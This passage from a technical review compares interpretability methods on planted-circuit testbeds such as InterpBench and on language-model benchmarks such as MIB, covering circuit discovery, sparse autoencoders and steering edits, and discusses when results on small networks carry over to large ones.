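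The methods that teams submitted to the competition don't show whether results on the planted network carry over to language models, because none of them has a score on that network. Several did well on language models. One team averaged the scores of several existing methods, and another discarded connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. A third team scored whole paths through the network instead of single connections. On the indirect-object task, its method had a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5, where random selection scores 0.72. A result on one language model may therefore not carry over to another, even for the same task.

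### Edits with learned features

Linear probes with the correct labels did better than sparse autoencoders on board games and planted features. MIB reports a similar result for edits to language models. Arad and colleagues list twelve combinations of model and variable for which researchers tried both the supervised method distributed alignment search and autoencoder features. Distributed alignment search had the better average across layers in eleven of them. Choosing among the entries of the activation vector itself did better than choosing among autoencoder features in all twelve, though sometimes by only a point.

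The evidence on steering is more mixed. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering language models towards a concept, reports that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. In what they call a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?* (2026), Jørgensen and Hansen chose and labelled the features with a supervised procedure. The autoencoders then came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, on the same benchmark. This suggests that part of the earlier shortfall came from picking the wrong features or mislabelling them. The coverage score for chess avoids that problem because it uses the true board to find the best feature for each fact. On ordinary text, finding the right feature is a separate step that can go wrong.

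Newer comparisons on natural text point in both directions. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which Gurgurov and colleagues steered Llama-3.1 into answering in 32 different languages. The score is the harmonic mean of two quantities, the share of answers in the target language and their rated relevance:

score = 2 × language × relevance / (language + relevance).

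If 90 per cent of the answers are in the right language but their relevance is 0.5, the score is 0.64, or 64 on the table's 100-point scale.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 84.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt, in English | 67.7 |
| Linear probe direction | 48.6 |
| Difference between average autoencoder features | 42.3 |

The autoencoder edit scored half as high as the same calculation on the raw activations, but the researchers made the two edits at different layers, so according to the survey the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The probe scored low, even though probe directions worked very well for editing Othello boards. This resembles the result for hidden Markov processes, where the best directions for reading a belief had little effect on the output.

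The order is reversed in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026), which aimed to make models reason step by step without asking them to. Both edits used the same layer. One added the average difference between activations with and without a request for reasoning, calculated on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The other used an autoencoder feature. The feature improved accuracy more in every model, and it also helped on BBH, a more varied set of reasoning problems, where the average difference worked poorly. The paper suggests that the average difference had picked up peculiarities of the mathematics problems.

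The testbeds therefore give no general ranking of these methods that carries over to natural language. Supervised directions usually work best when the researcher can label the property exactly and tests the edit on similar inputs, as in the board games. When either condition fails, the testbeds offer little guidance about which method will work better.

### When failure on a small network predicts failure on a large one

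Gupta and colleagues' worst-case argument is that a method that fails on InterpBench won't give faithful results on large language models. They also caution that results on InterpBench may not represent larger models. Both statements can be true if the small networks are easier in every way that matters to the method. They are certainly easier in many ways. For example, the indirect-object network has six layers with four attention heads each, and its residual stream has 64 dimensions, compared with 768 in GPT-2 small.

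Plain EAP is a counterexample to the worst-case claim. It did poorly on InterpBench's planted networks, possibly because the planting procedure had flattened their gradients. But in MIB's eleven language-model results, its CMD is between 0.01 and 0.18, compared with 0.68 to 0.75 for random selection. Gupta and colleagues call a circuit faithful if the network still performs the task after everything outside the circuit is replaced. By that standard, the circuits EAP finds in language models are fairly faithful.

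Plain EAP still does much worse by CPR on some models. For indirect objects in Qwen-2.5, it scores 0.26, compared with 1.63 for both integrated-gradient versions. A faithful circuit may also differ from the one the model uses. But one counterexample is enough to refute the general rule. MIB's largest model has only 8 billion parameters, but larger models would give no more reason to expect gradients in a network that nobody planted to behave like the flattened gradients in a planted one.

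The rule also fails for methods that need something small networks don't have. Sparse autoencoders need more features than a single-task network has. Automated interpretation, in which a language model describes a feature from the passages that activate it, needs passages of real text. If either method failed on InterpBench, that would not be evidence against using the method on a language model.

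A weaker version of the argument is sound. If a method fails on a small network, and we know the cause and have reason to think that large models share it, we should expect the method to fail there too. Researchers can look for the cause by changing the testbed. To check whether flat gradients caused plain EAP to fail, for example, they could plant the same circuits again but stop training while the gradients are still large. If plain EAP then found the circuits, the original failure would have come from how the circuits were planted. If it still failed, the case against EAP would be stronger. Planting the same circuit by several procedures would also help, since the training technique strongly affected how easily researchers could detect planted quirks.

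A method's success in a synthetic world is weaker evidence about natural language than a well-understood failure, because the small network may lack the difficulties that would make the method fail on ordinary text.

### How text differs from a testbed

Ordinary text has no agreed state and no rule for how one change affects everything else. Suppose an edit makes a model treat Paris as a city in Japan. MIB includes RAVEL, a set of prompts about cities, which treats country, continent and language as separate attributes and tests whether a method can change one without changing the others. But someone who learned that Paris was in Japan might reasonably conclude that it was in Asia. The rules of Othello determine every consequence of recolouring a disc, but the researcher has to decide which consequences should follow from moving Paris to Japan, so a low score may result from that decision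 rather than from a bad edit.

Language models also use the same components for many tasks. An edit to a single-task network can't damage other tasks, but in a language model, an edit that works perfectly on prompts about indirect objects may change how the model handles names elsewhere. Researchers therefore need to test it on unrelated prompts too. They also can't assume that a circuit works for every variant of a task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits on 136 pairs of variants of the same task. The circuit for each variant failed on the other in only seven pairs, but an edit based on one of those circuits could work for one wording of a task and fail for another.

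Natural-language training data are also uneven. Random Othello games expose a network to a wide range of positions, whereas text describes some situations millions of times and others hardly at all. An edit can easily create a combination of facts that almost nobody has written about. If the model then answers strangely, the edit may have changed the right representation but left the model in a state it never learned to handle. An average success rate hides this problem, so researchers should report common and rare combinations separately. Planted circuits have a similar limit. Gupta and colleagues note that their training keeps components outside the circuit constant on the task's own inputs, but not necessarily on other inputs.

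Many continuations of a text are acceptable, so it is hard to say how strong an edit should be. Othello also allows several moves, but when games are played at random, each legal move has a known probability. Suppose a correct edit would raise the probability of an answer in French from 10 to 40 per cent. If edits are scored by counting French answers, one that raises it to 100 per cent will score higher, as long as the answers remain relevant. Researchers who tune an edit to such a score may therefore make it too strong, and they have no exact probability to check it against.

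Finally, later layers may undo an edit, as they sometimes did in Othello-GPT. A language model with dozens of layers and a long prompt has more opportunities to undo one, although how often this happens is unknown. The strictness loss makes it unlikely in InterpBench networks, so a method that edits one place once could pass on InterpBench and fail on a language model. After a failed edit, researchers should probe later layers to check whether the change survived, and repeat the edit there if it didn't. Otherwise they may conclude that the model doesn't use the edited representation when later layers have only restored it.

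### What small networks do better

These differences don't matter when a small network is used to show that an inference is invalid. Makelov and colleagues' network with three hidden units gives the right answer after every swap, although the edit works through a unit that is idle in ordinary runs. A perfect score therefore doesn't prove that a network uses the edited direction. Anyone who draws that inference about a language model has to explain why it is valid there when it fails for three units. The network's simplicity helps here because a reader can check every number by hand.

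Known answers are especially useful when a method becomes more flexible. In the MIB competition, one team added a non-linear step to distributed alignment search. For edits to a city's continent in Llama-3.1, the step raised the average success rate from 75 to 84 per cent. Arad and colleagues warn that very flexible methods can find variables that a model doesn't have, and ask for more controls. Researchers can't tell from the language-model scores alone whether the extra nine points come from a better search or from a search that supplies part of the answer. They can find out on a small network with a known algorithm by running the same search for a scrambled version of that algorithm.

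Such checks also take little compute. Gupta and colleagues usually needed between one and eight hours on a single graphics processor to train an InterpBench network. Researchers can therefore plant a circuit many times, changing only the random seed, the number of heads or the strength of one loss. Language models usually differ from one another in size, training data and architecture at once, so researchers comparing two of them can rarely tell which difference was responsible for a result.

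When the true circuit is known, researchers can also see what kind of mistakes a method makes. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tested a new method, CircuitLasso, on 16 InterpBench networks. It made as many errors as EAP with integrated gradients on 11 of them, and the error counts differed by one connection on the other five. For CircuitLasso and the two versions of EAP, between 72 and 81 per cent of the errors were true connections that the method had missed. Missed connections matter for editing because if a researcher changes a signal along every connection in an incomplete circuit, the original signal can still travel along the missing ones. Faithfulness scores on a language model can't separate missed connections from false ones, since nobody has the list of true connections.

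Researchers can use known answers to test the scores themselves, as *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* did for faithfulness, but only if the scores don't depend on natural language. Chanin could check three common autoencoder scores against planted features, but not automated interpretation, which needs real text, or RAVEL, which needs a real language model to edit.
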